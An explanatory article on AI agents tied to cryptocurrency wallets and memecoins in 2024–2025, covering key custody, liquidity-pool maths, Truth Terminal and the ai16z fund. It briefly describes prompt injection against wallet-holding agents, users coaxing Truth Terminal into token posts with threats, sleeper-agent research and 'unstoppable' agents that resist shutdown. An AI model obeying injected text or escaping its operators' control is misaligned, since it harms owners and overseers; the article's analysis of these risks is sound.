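# AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets and tokens, 2024 to 2025

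## What a program needs in order to own money on a blockchain

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output triggers actions such as posting a message or making a payment. In 2024 and 2025, developers connected many agents to cryptocurrency wallets, and traders launched and bought tokens named after the agents. Some agents became linked to holdings worth millions of dollars, at least on paper.

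Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers store and update under common rules. On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, Ethereum or Solana, anyone can read the whole ledger and submit new entries, and no bank decides who may have an account. A program therefore needs only a secret number to have an address there, whereas a bank account requires a legal person with identity papers.

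### Keys, signatures and addresses

The secret number is the private key. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the Ethereum blockchain's developer documentation, describes how software makes one. The software picks a random string of 64 hexadecimal characters, then uses it to compute a second number, the public key. A hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, shortens the public key into an address that works much like an account number. Nobody can feasibly work back from the address to the private key. Creating the keys and address is free, and a program can do it as easily as a person can.

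To make a payment, the holder of the private key writes a transaction containing the recipient's address, the amount, a limit on fees and a running count that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. Signing software combines the transaction with the key to produce a signature. Every computer on the network can use the signature to check that the key's holder approved this exact payment, but the signature doesn't reveal the key. Coins are balances on the ledger, so they never move into or out of a device, and the key lets its holder change those balances. A wallet is the software that holds or uses private keys, though people also use the word for the addresses and funds that the keys control. Anyone who copies a key can spend everything at its address, and if the only copy is lost, those funds can't be spent again.

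*Transactions*, from the same documentation, describes an account that can start a payment as one "managed by a human". Yet no field in the transaction holds a name or shows whether a person or a script signed it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between cryptocurrency and AI edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, lists users' ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification among the features that matter most for AI. Regulation has mostly applied where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money and back.

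Every transaction carries a fee, which the sender normally pays in the network's own currency. In the documentation's example, the fee for a plain transfer is 0.0042 ether. A new address can receive money immediately but ordinarily cannot send any until it holds a little ether. A program that has just created its own key has an empty account, so its first coins have to come from someone else.

Once a payment has gone through, it is almost impossible to reverse. On Ethereum, the signed transaction first waits in a public pool until a validator, a participant who has deposited 32 ether, puts it into a block. Other validators then vote on the block, which becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of all deposited ether have backed it. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, an attacker would have to lose at least a third of all deposited ether, worth many billions of dollars, to reverse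 a final block. Other blockchains reach agreement by different rules, but their users also have no support desk to ask for a reversal. Nobody can therefore take back a payment an agent has received or recover one it has sent by mistake.

### How a language model comes to make payments

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness feeds it information, carries out the actions its output calls for and reports the results back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loop as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome.

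In one turn of the loop with a wallet attached, the harness might give the model its current balance, some recent messages from the public and a description of a tool for sending money. The model's output names the tool, a recipient and an amount. The harness passes these to the wallet software, which builds, signs and broadcasts the transaction. On the next turn, the model's input includes the receipt. The private key can stay inside the wallet software throughout, so a report that an agent "signed" a payment usually means that someone had set up the software to sign whatever transaction the model's output specified.

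Systems differ greatly in how much the software may do without a person. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI agents for blockchains, sorts them by what the user supplies: a question to answer, an instruction to turn into a transaction, or a goal to pursue over many steps. It calls the goal-directed kind largely experimental. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) makes finer distinctions between agents that only read the ledger, those that prepare transactions for a person to approve, those that spend within limits a person has delegated to them, and those that sign on their own. For ownership, the most important step is from preparing a payment to signing it, because a person no longer has to approve the payment. Agents that also pay for their own operation from their earnings remain rare, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) places them in one of the emptiest regions of its map of existing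 projects.

Connecting a model to a wallet is riskier than connecting it to most other tools. Algithami observes that a bad transaction can cause a permanent loss, whereas a bad call to a weather service yields a wrong forecast. Another danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where the agent will read it, to make the agent act against its operator's wishes. An agent that answers strangers on social media constantly reads text that could contain such an attack. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." A payment that the agent was tricked into making carries the same valid signature as any other, so the blockchain does not stop it.

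### Who holds the key

Press reports about an agent with "its own wallet" can describe quite different arrangements.

- The operator, the person or company that runs the agent and pays for its hosting, may keep the key on the agent's server. This is the simplest set-up. The agent can spend the money, but so can the operator, and so can anyone who breaks into the server.
- A custody company may hold the key and sign when it receives a request with the right credentials. The company can impose limits or close the customer's account.
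- Several people may share control through a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when a set number of them sign, for example three out of five. The agent may have one of the keys, or none, in which case it can only propose payments.
- A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that moves funds by fixed rules, may hold the money. Such an account has no private key at all. Its code might cap daily spending or allow payments only to certain addresses. It cannot act unprompted, however: a transaction from outside has to set it off.
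- A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor, may generate and use the key where even the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read it.

An outsider can see on the ledger that a smart contract controls an address. With an ordinary address, the ledger shows a valid signature but not who or what produced it. A key that only a program can reach looks the same as one that the operator also keeps on a laptop, so the claim that an agent controls its own funds needs evidence from outside the ledger.

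### Memecoins and stablecoins

The kind of money a program holds matters as much as who can sign transactions with it. In a few minutes, anyone can create a token, a tradeable unit recorded by a smart contract or blockchain program. Most of the tokens that traders attached to AI agents were memecoins, which give their holders no claim on any income or assets. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Staff Under New Administration Issues Statement* (2025) reports that staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission described memecoins in February 2025 as "akin to collectibles", with little or no use and a value that rests mainly on demand and speculation. Many memecoins are first sold on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy more.

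A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The US GENIUS Act requires issuers of payment stablecoins to redeem them for a fixed amount of money (St. Louis Fed). Issuers must also hold at least a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-dated Treasury bills or similar assets for each dollar of coins (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An agent with 50,000 dollar-stablecoins can therefore buy very nearly $50,000 worth of server time, provided that the issuer does not freeze the coins, whereas an agent whose memecoins have a quoted value of $50,000 may be able to buy much less.

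### Paper wealth and spendable money

The reason lies in how these tokens trade. Many change hands through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two assets and sets a price from the ratio between them. The common rule is

x × y = k

where x is the number of tokens in the pool, y is the number of dollars (in practice usually a stablecoin or the blockchain's own currency) and k is a constant. A trade must leave the product unchanged, if one ignores fees. From this rule *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) derives what a trader gets out: someone who puts in Δx tokens receives y × Δx / (x + Δx) dollars.

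Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000. The price is $0.10 and k is 100 billion. Someone who holds 500,000 tokens, worth $50,000 at that price, sells them all. The pool now contains 1,500,000 tokens, so its dollars must fall to 100 billion divided by 1,500,000, or about $66,667. The seller receives the difference, about $33,333. The price falls to about $0.044, less than half of what it was.

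The loss depends on how large the sale is relative to the pool:

| Tokens sold | Value at $0.10 each | Dollars received | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $0.098 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,091 | $0.083 |
| 500,000 | $50,000 | $33,333 | $0.044 |
| 9,000,000 | $900,000 | $90,000 | $0.001 |

A holder can never get the full $100,000 in the pool, however many tokens they sell. If ten million tokens exist and one million of them are in the pool, the market capitalisation, which is the last price times the number of tokens, is $1 million. But if the owners of the other nine million tokens sold them all, they would get only $90,000 in total. Conversely, a buyer who spends $10,000 in this pool raises the price by 21%, to $0.121, which adds $210,000 to the market capitalisation.

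A seller may receive more than the formula for one pool predicts, because a token may trade in several pools and on exchanges, and new buyers may arrive during the sale. The seller may also receive less, because pending transactions are public. Algithami describes how traders profit by placing their own orders before and after a large one, at the expense of whoever placed it. A headline figure for an agent's holdings of its own token is therefore of little use without knowing how much money is available to buy the token.

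Market capitalisation is also a poor guide to how much money an agent manages. ElizaOS, a platform that began as an AI-run investment fund, reached a peak market capitalisation of $2.7 billion, according to figures cited by Allen and colleagues. The assets it managed peaked at $22.9 million, less than a hundredth of that.

### Two senses of autonomy

Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among five common misconceptions in the field. They trace it to a word that AI researchers and blockchain developers use differently. Companies that sell wallets for agents often advertise this idea, saying that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" by itself.

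For AI researchers, an autonomous system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following prewritten rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy, though decision-making autonomy is a plainer name. Blockchain developers who call a smart contract autonomous mean that it has execution autonomy, so it keeps running despite attempts to tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A simple smart contract has a lot of execution autonomy but makes no real decisions. A language-model agent on a rented server has little execution autonomy, because its operator can stop it by switching off the server, even though its output may determine every trade.

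Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet provides automation rather than either kind of autonomy. Payments go through without a person approving each one, and a conventional financial company could offer that as well. They do take seriously the prospect of agents with both kinds of autonomy, which they call "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", and they treat how to detect and shut down such an agent on decentralised infrastructure as an open research problem. But a key alone does not make an agent autonomous in both ways, because the agent also needs a computer to run on and a model to call, and somebody usually owns both.

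Four questions therefore apply to each of the agents of 2024 and 2025. The first is where its money came from. A gift, a rise in a token's price and a fee for work all increase the balance, but only the fee suggests that the agent could earn more by doing the same again. The second is who could sign transactions. If the operator had a copy of the key, the agent kept the funds only as long as the operator allowed it. The third is what humans did. People may have chosen the trades, approved the posts, launched the token or written the instructions that made a particular payment likely, and descriptions of these agents often omit this work. The fourth is who paid for the server and the model, because whoever could stop paying could stop the agent, however much money it held.

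## Truth Terminal, the chatbot that was given a fortune

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer from New Zealand, built and runs it. Strangers created cryptocurrencies based on its jokes and sent some of the tokens to its wallet, which had a quoted value of more than $66 million in early 2025. The bot could not spend any of the money without Ayrey, and by his account it could not post without him either. The Donut (2024), a daily newsletter, nonetheless called it the "first known autonomous AI millionaire in history".

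### Two Claudes and a fine-tuned Llama

In March 2024, Ayrey set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, talking to each other with no person in the conversation. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires in 2025 that he had steered one copy towards subjects such as consciousness. The other had a prompt that made it imitate a computer. He published the transcripts, eventually more than 9,000, on a website named Infinite Backrooms. About a third drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the copies wrote a mock scripture about "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then wrote a paper about religions invented by AI, with Claude as co-author. Its main example was this "Goatse Gospel".

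Ayrey used Claude through Anthropic's ordinary service for developers and got the strange output with long, strange prompts, some of which he wrote with help from other copies of Claude. He did not fine-tune Claude, which would have meant training it further to change the numbers inside the model. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, wrongly refers to a "modified version" of Claude, and others wrongly say that Ayrey fine-tuned it.

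Ayrey fine-tuned the model behind Truth Terminal from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. He must have started with a version earlier than Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the bot's first post. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, an overview current in November 2026, names the version as Llama 3.1. That is wrong for the original bot, though Ayrey could have switched later.

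The training data was about 500 megabytes. It included Ayrey's conversations with Claude, the paper on AI religions and, according to Solana Compass's summary of a TechCrunch profile, his journal entries. Ayrey wanted an imitation of himself that could keep talking to Claude while he did other things. A mistake in his code filled the data with exchanges in which Claude refused to go along with what he had typed. He told Pirate Wires that the result resembled him as an attention-seeking teenager on internet forums.

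The bot's X account published its first post on 17 June 2024, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, though Pirate Wires dates the account to July. Ayrey's software showed the model a selection of other people's posts and replies. The model posted by writing a command followed by the text of the message.

For almost three weeks the posts did not mention goatse. On 5 July they turned to 4chan, an anonymous message board known for crude humour, and on 8 July, a few hours after a user had asked about "deep shitposts", goatse appeared and became the account's main theme. Goatse was prominent in the training data, and once it had come up, users' replies and the bot's own earlier posts kept it in the model's input, which is enough to explain the change. There is only weak evidence for another interpretation, that Truth Terminal was a "sleeper agent", a model with a dormant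 behaviour that a particular trigger in its input switches on. In the research that made the term popular, experimenters trained a model to respond to a chosen trigger, such as a date, and compared its behaviour with and without the trigger. Nobody ran that comparison on Truth Terminal. Ayrey also told Pirate Wires that the model already had "a penchant for the goatse gospels" when he first turned it on, so the behaviour had not been dormant.

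### Andreessen's $50,000

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. According to Helm, a reporter for The Information, he began to chat and joke with the bot and flatter it. In July the two negotiated a grant in public posts. The bot's posts requested a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions, and the bot's reply accepted on the understanding that it would keep making fart jokes and writing poetry.

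Andreessen later explained the details on his firm's podcast, translated in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024). The model's output had mentioned a Bitcoin wallet that did not exist, so Ayrey set one up. Andreessen acknowledged that sending money to the bot amounted to sending it to Ayrey. He described only one purchase. The bot could not make pictures, and after some negotiation in text it "paid" Ayrey $1,000 to connect it to an image generator. Ayrey therefore both managed the account that paid and received the payment.

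The model's text amused a rich man enough that he gave $50,000. But he gave it as a patron, and nothing in the arrangement would bring in another $50,000.

### GOAT and the gifts

On 10 October 2024, the bot's account posted about an imaginary species named "Goatseus Maximus". About an hour later, an anonymous account replied with a link to a new token of that name, GOAT, on the Solana blockchain. The token's creator had used Pump.fun, a launchpad (a site that creates a token and its first market for a small fee). The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) attributes the launch to an anonymous developer. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot made the coin, and Andreessen says he had no part in it and owns none.

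In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) explains why a coin could appear so quickly. Swarms of bots on X look for jokes that are gaining attention and promote new memecoins based on them. Traders had already launched a coin for another AI account, Fi, which had exchanged posts with Truth Terminal. That coin failed, but it had brought memecoin promoters close to Truth Terminal.

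About two hours after the link to GOAT appeared, Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin. According to Solana Compass, he told the BBC in October 2025 that he asked several times and got a yes each time, so he approved the post.

Asking more than once was a sensible check, because a language model's output is partly random and one yes could have been a fluke. If the model had been equally likely to answer yes or no, it would have given five yeses in a row only about 3% of the time. Still, the consistent yes was not much of a judgement about an investment. Ayrey had trained the model on goatse material, its recent posts were about Goatseus Maximus, and the question concerned a coin with that name, so a yes was to be expected.

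A user then asked the bot for a Solana address to send tokens to, and the account posted one. By 15 October people had sent it about 1.93 million GOAT, which Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) valued at around $635,000. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* counted more than 300 kinds of token in the wallet, most of them with no real value, and compared the wallet to a billboard. Its contents were public, so a person who had just made a coin could advertise it by sending some to the bot, at almost no cost. If the bot then mentioned the coin, the sender's remaining tokens might rise in price.

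Fartcoin, which became the most valuable of the gifts, began in a similar way. In one of the Infinite Backrooms transcripts, Truth Terminal generated a list of ideas for raising money and named Fartcoin as the favourite. Unknown traders found the passage and launched the token on Pump.fun.

### What Ayrey did

Ayrey has described his part in the posts several times, with different emphasis. When traders accused him in October 2024 of writing them himself, he replied that the bot "writes all of its own tweets", as The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports. Lazar reported the same week that the bot could post what it liked, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it would answer. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected among "branches", alternative continuations that the model had generated. A year later he told the BBC that the bot could not tweet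 without his input, and compared the work to handling "a very poorly behaved dog". He said that if a draft looked harmful, he asked for more options and picked the one that best matched what the AI seemed to want.

These statements are compatible if the model wrote the posts and Ayrey chose which ones to publish, perhaps more strictly in 2025 than at the start. They conflict with The Block's description of a bot that posts "without human intervention".

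Choosing among drafts can give a person a great deal of influence. If a model produces a certain kind of message in one draft out of ten, someone who reads 20 drafts has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰) and can publish it without writing a word. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* suggests that something similar may have happened in the Andreessen episode. Its best guess is that Ayrey nudged the bot towards the billionaire at a time when hundreds of people were trying to get its attention. Ayrey denies putting messages into the bot's prompts.

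On 20 October the account misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and many followers concluded that a person must be typing. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before partly recovering. But language models also make spelling mistakes, especially when their input is full of them, and Ayrey said that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X. Correct spelling would not have ruled out human involvement either, since a person could have chosen the post from a dozen drafts.

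Ayrey said in the same week that he controlled the bot's wallet. Blockworks confirms that the bot could not sign transactions, and Lazar points out that trying to trick it into sending money was pointless because it could act only through Ayrey.

| Step | What the model's output contributed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The grant | Posts asking for money | Andreessen made the offer; Ayrey set up the wallet and received the bitcoin |
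| GOAT | A post that supplied the name | An unknown person created the token |
| The endorsement | Repeated yeses and the text of the post | Ayrey asked the question and approved the post |
| The gifts | A post that gave out an address | Strangers sent tokens; Ayrey controlled the wallet |

Ayrey's control of the wallet probably kept the money from being lost. Outsiders could easily influence the model's output. Pirate Wires reports that the model once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. In other conversations, it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoins. If the model had been able to sign payments, either kind of output could have emptied the wallet, as happened with some later agents that could sign them.

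Press coverage often left this out. The Donut wrote that Ayrey had set the bot up to operate autonomously on X and on "certain crypto blockchain systems". *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) introduced the bot as a chatbot that generates posts autonomously. A few journalists were more careful at the time. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* opened with the claim that an AI was about to become a crypto millionaire on its own, then took it back with "Or… not."

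Lazar reverses the usual description and calls Ayrey "the agent's agent". In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. On this reading, the bot was the principal and Ayrey carried out its wishes. This fits how Ayrey behaved, since he asked the model about GOAT before he posted and built a wallet because its output had mentioned one. However, a principal can dismiss an agent or sue for a breach of duty. Truth Terminal could do neither, while Ayrey could retrain it, ignore it or switch it off. He chose to follow its output, and he decided which output counted as its wishes.

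Ayrey told Agnew that the agency might lie in the model, which had persuaded him to act for it "through the sheer force of its humor", or in the ideas, which had led strangers to make coins. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist interviewed by the BBC, compared the bot's followers to an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief, and said that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them. Even if he is right, people gave away valuable things in response to a model's text. Lazar's larger concern also holds whether or not the bot has desires. GOAT rose partly because two chatbots and many promotional bots reacted to one another, and nobody could have predicted the outcome by studying any one of them.

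### How much the wallet was worth

Reports give very different figures for Truth Terminal's wealth, mainly because they cover different days and sometimes measure different things. The GOAT rows below assume a constant holding of 1.93 million tokens.

| Date | What the figure covers | Quoted value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | GOAT | $635,000 (Arkham) |
| 20 October 2024 | GOAT at $0.52 | $1.0 million (Lazar) |
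| 21 October 2024 | GOAT at its low of $0.21 | $405,000 (from The Defiant's price) |
| 25 October 2024 | GOAT at about $0.70 | $1.35 million (from Lazar's price) |
| Late 2024 | GOAT at its peak of about $1.30 | $2.5 million (from Pirate Wires' market capitalisation) |
| Early 2025 | The whole wallet | Over $66 million (BBC, via Solana Compass) |

Truth Terminal stopped being a millionaire within about a day because of a spelling mistake, then became one again the same week. The Block says it first reached a million slightly earlier, on 18 October, because of a jump in Fartcoin. The Block may have counted more of the wallet than Lazar did.

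GOAT's market capitalisation reached $1.3 billion, a figure often quoted in stories about the bot, but the bot held only 0.2% of the roughly one billion tokens. Ayrey personally held another 1.25 million, which he said had been gifts. He had given some to friends and AI researchers, and had made no trades since the excitement began because he knew too much about the bot to trade fairly. The two holdings total about 3.2 million tokens, consistent with Blockworks' estimate that Ayrey controlled 0.3% of the supply across both wallets.

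The $66 million must therefore have come mostly from other tokens. In January 2025 Fartcoin reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion, or about $2.40 for each of its roughly one billion tokens. The bot's wallet held about 20 million of them at the time, worth some $48 million. Most of the $66 million was therefore a single gift of tokens that had been left untouched and had risen in value.

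Some of the gifts could not have been sold for anything like their quoted value. The most extreme case was SCOOP, a coin that enthusiasts made after they found an outline for it in the old transcripts. The outline gave half of the supply to the coin's inventor, so they sent that share to Truth Terminal. It was quoted at more than $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Lazar thought that the bot could probably have sold its 0.2% of GOAT for a good part of its value without moving the market. Its 2% of Fartcoin would have been harder to sell than the GOAT but easier than the SCOOP.

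### From one keyholder to a committee

In October 2024 the wallet's safety depended on Ayrey. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* translates a statement in which he promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them.

On 29 October attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account. They used it to promote a fake "Infinite Backrooms" token and made about $600,000 before the price collapsed, according to a report by The Block that Solana Compass cites. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who was gambling the proceeds away in online casinos. The attackers did not get into the bot's own account or its wallets. But traders had learned that a post connected with Truth Terminal could raise a token's price, so control of Ayrey's account was enough to make money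 from the bot's fame.

Ayrey's team then moved the bot's funds to new wallets. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk* reports that Ayrey announced the last of the transfers on 27 November. The move made traders nervous because a transfer to a safer address can look like preparation for a sale.

TechCrunch reported that by December nobody could move the funds without approval from Ayrey and other members of a "Truth Terminal council". If a multi-signature wallet enforced this rule, Ayrey could not have paid out money alone, but if the members had only agreed to consult one another, whoever had the key could still have moved the money.

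In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. CoinGape reports that he had also assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as the bot's agents and advocates and provide training data. According to Pirate Wires, the foundation would let the AI enter contracts with the help of human custodians. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey considered this a short-term solution and hoped the bot would eventually become an autonomous entity.

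### Selling 15 million Fartcoin

The same announcement disclosed the first large sale. At the start of January, Ayrey and the bot's finance committee had discussed how to manage the wallet without upsetting the market for its tokens. They accepted an anonymous offer to buy 15 million Fartcoin in a private deal. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that the sale was on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". CryptoRank explains that the buyer was supposed to keep them for the long term.

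After the sale, the wallet still held about 5.1 million Fartcoin, worth $7.41 million at the 23 January price of $1.45. (CryptoRank gives "5.1B", but only 5.1 million fits its dollar figure.) At that price, the 15 million would have had a quoted value of $21.75 million.

An open sale would probably have raised much less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all trading took place in one liquidity pool that held 10 million Fartcoin and $14.5 million, which gives the right price of $1.45. By the formula for such pools, a sale of 15 million tokens would have brought in

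14.5 × 15 / (10 + 15) = $8.7 million

or 40% of the quoted value. The price would have dropped to about $0.23, and the 5.1 million tokens left in the wallet would have gone from $7.4 million to $1.2 million. Other markets and new buyers could have made the real loss smaller. But other holders were watching the bot's wallet, and some would have rushed to sell as soon as its tokens began to move.

A private sale avoids this, but a buyer who promises to hold a memecoin for a long time takes on the risk that it collapses, and would normally want a discount. The $21.75 million is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the wallet received than as the actual amount. The promise also protected the value of the seller's remaining tokens only as long as the buyer kept it, because an ordinary token transfer does not prevent the new owner from selling the next day.

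The deal turned a gift of memecoins into real money, though less than the headline figure. It required a human committee, a negotiation and a buyer willing to take a large block. By January the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, and few of the other gifts could have attracted such a buyer.

Shortly after the announcement, a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth about $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Ayrey had been planning to increase the bot's holding of GOAT, so many traders assumed that people connected with Truth Terminal had made the swap.

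### The position in late 2026

Solana Compass reports that the wallet's value has fallen a long way since early 2025 but gives no current figure. Almost all of the holdings were memecoins, so the wallet's value rises and falls with their prices. Ayrey has added a filter that reduces the bot's exposure to cryptocurrency talk.

The legal arrangement is still unfinished. The non-profit is now called Truth Collective. Ayrey said in January 2025 that he had set it up, but the BBC described it that October as planned, and the project's own roadmap still marks the "legal container" as in progress. The Collective is meant to own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until the law allows an AI to own property. The roadmap lists legal personhood for the bot as a long-term goal.

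Lazar notes that the law for now treats an agent as software that somebody operates, and he doubted that the US tax authorities would be much impressed by a plan to give Truth Terminal authority over its wallet. He asks whether this treatment should change for an agent that supports itself for years from its own resources and can suffer gains and losses. Truth Terminal is a poor test of that question, because other people's money has kept the project going. Ayrey runs the bot through a research lab, Upward Spiral, and in October 2025 the BBC reported that two venture firms and a private backer were paying for it.

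## ai16z, the fund with an AI as its named manager

Two weeks after GOAT appeared, Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched ai16z, an investment fund on Solana with an AI as its named manager. He named the fund after a16z, the usual short name for Andreessen Horowitz, and called the manager "Marc AIndreessen", after the firm's co-founder. In January 2025 the fund's token reached a market capitalisation of about $2.6 billion, roughly a hundred times the value of what the fund owned. According to the project's records, people made the large decisions about the fund's money. In August 2026 Walters said that the project had handed over what remained to token buyers who had sued.

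### Paying in and getting out

The fund opened on 24 October 2024 on daos.fun, a site for raising and running investment funds. According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), people paid into a fund and received its tokens, and a manager traded with the money for a fixed period. If the fund did well, holders could redeem their tokens for a share of its assets, or sell them if the market price was higher. ElizaOS's promotional page *daos.fun* adds that all the first buyers paid the same price in SOL, Solana's own currency, and that the assets stayed locked while the tokens traded. ai16z was due to expire after one year.

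In ai16z's notes on its first week, a backer named Elijah says he spent 80 SOL and found that he owned 17% of the tokens. If everyone paid the same price, the first sale raised only about 470 SOL, or some $80,000 at the time.

Three days after the launch, the fund held about $1 million, mostly in degenai, a memecoin named after an earlier bot of Walters's that imitated a retired cryptocurrency trader. According to the notes, the fund "was sent" a large amount of degenai, and the makers of an unofficial AI Marc coin sent 4.2% of their supply. As with Truth Terminal, most of the early wealth seems to have come from gifts of memecoins. The fund was also supposed to spend its fees on more degenai, which would have pushed up the price of its largest holding. The notes give the fee as 1% for management in one place and 8% of profits in another.

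### An AI that took tips

Walters planned for AI Marc, as the project usually called the agent, to trade on recommendations from the fund's members. Anyone with enough tokens could talk to the agent in a private channel. By early 2025, ai16z described "partners" as members with at least 100,000 tokens, which cost about $247,000 at the January peak.

A member's tip consisted of a token's address and a level of confidence. The software tracked how much money the agent would have made by following the tip. Good tips raised the member's trust score and bad ones lowered it. *Marc AIndreeson*, a page of ElizaOS's documentation, describes a score between 0 and 1, which a public leaderboard would show out of 100. Each tip's weight was to depend on this score and on how many of the fund's tokens the member held.

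The project planned three phases: tests, then simulated trades, then real ones. Simulated trades let a new member build a reputation without risking the fund's money, but they leave out how a purchase changes the price. In the earlier example of a liquidity pool with 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, a simulation that uses the quoted price of $0.10 would record that $10,000 buys 100,000 tokens. A real purchase would get only 90,909 and raise the price to $0.121.

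A dishonest member could profit from the difference. Suppose a member already holds 100,000 of the tokens, recommends them, and sells as soon as the fund has bought. The member receives $10,901 instead of the $9,091 the same sale would have brought before the purchase. The fund can now sell its new tokens for only $8,190, so the member's extra $1,810 comes entirely from the fund. Weighting tips by token holdings discourages this only a little, since a member who owns 5% of the fund bears about $90 of the loss. A patient member could also build a high score with honest tips during the simulation and use it for one such trade later. ElizaOS's page lists gaming, collusion and unequal information among the risks, and proposes audits, detection of odd patterns, and deposits that members would stake on their reputation.

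### A hundred dollars for one dollar of assets

The token rose far faster than the fund's assets, helped by an X post from Marc Andreessen. He had noticed that AI Marc's profile promised to beat him, and replied "GAUNTLET THROWN".

| Date | Market capitalisation | Assets in the fund | Price of $1 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 October 2024, at the high | $96.6 million | about $1 million | $97 |
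| 27 October 2024, afternoon | about $50 million | about $1 million | $50 |
| 29 December 2024 | $1.5 billion | about $25 million | $60 |
| 2 January 2025 | $2.6 billion | about $25 million | $104 |

The October figures come from The Block, the December figure from IQ.wiki, and the peak from ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, a summary of a later lawsuit. The $25 million figure comes from ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, the fund's website in January 2025, and is close to the $22.9 million maximum that Allen and colleagues cite. The fund may have held less in December, which would make the premium even higher.

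Someone who bought $1,000 of tokens at the October high got a claim on about $10 of assets, mostly another memecoin. The manager would have had to grow the fund's assets 97-fold for the buyer to redeem those tokens for $1,000 a year later.

Buyers were mostly paying for something other than the fund's assets, and many wanted a stake in Eliza, the software for building agents that Walters had released alongside the fund. OAK Research's *A closer look at Ai16z (AI16Z)* (2025) called the token the only way to gain exposure to the software's success, but acknowledged that the token had no use beyond governance. Anyone could use Eliza without buying the token, and holding it gave no ownership of the code. In 2026, Walters abandoned the token and said that he was starting again "since I own the IP", as The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports.

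The Eliza software brought the fund some assets, because the project encouraged anyone who launched a token with it to give the fund 10% of the supply as a "tribute". As the fund became more famous, it could attract more tributes, which made it look richer. But its $25 million of assets could not justify a valuation of $2.6 billion, and most of the difference came from buyers betting that someone else would pay more.

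### What the agent traded

The launch letter, signed "Marc AIndreessen, Founding AI", promised "a high degree of autonomy" from the start. The project's FAQ that week put autonomous trading in the "near future". At a Q&A on 27 October, Walters said the software was still on test servers. According to ClaimDepot, the news site Protos reported on 30 October that humans were operating the agent.

ElizaOS's page on the agent, which probably dates from about December 2024, describes a "liquidation phase" in which the agent sold tokens that the fund held. It followed two rules:

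- If less than $500,000 of a token had changed hands in the past 24 hours, the agent sold no more than $500 worth at a time, with at least five hours between sales.
- If more had changed hands, it waited for someone to buy and then sold an amount equal to a random 20–40% of that purchase.

Both rules are sensible ways to sell a token without crashing its price, but a short script with a price feed and a random number generator could follow them. Neither needs a language model's judgement about what to sell or why. Seventy per cent of the profits went into ai16z's own token, and according to the page, the agent had bought more than 200,000 of these tokens. The page doesn't give dates for individual trades or an overall profit or loss. At the January peak, 200,000 tokens were quoted at about $494,000. If the fund had kept them and later swapped them for the project's replacement token, they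 would have been worth about $300 in December 2026.

In January 2025 the project's membership document stated that AI Marc and the Degen Spartan bot handled the fund "through autonomous trading". The fund's website advertised the same thing, but also listed the "autonomous investor" among the products the team was still working on. That listing fits better with how the project managed its money that month.

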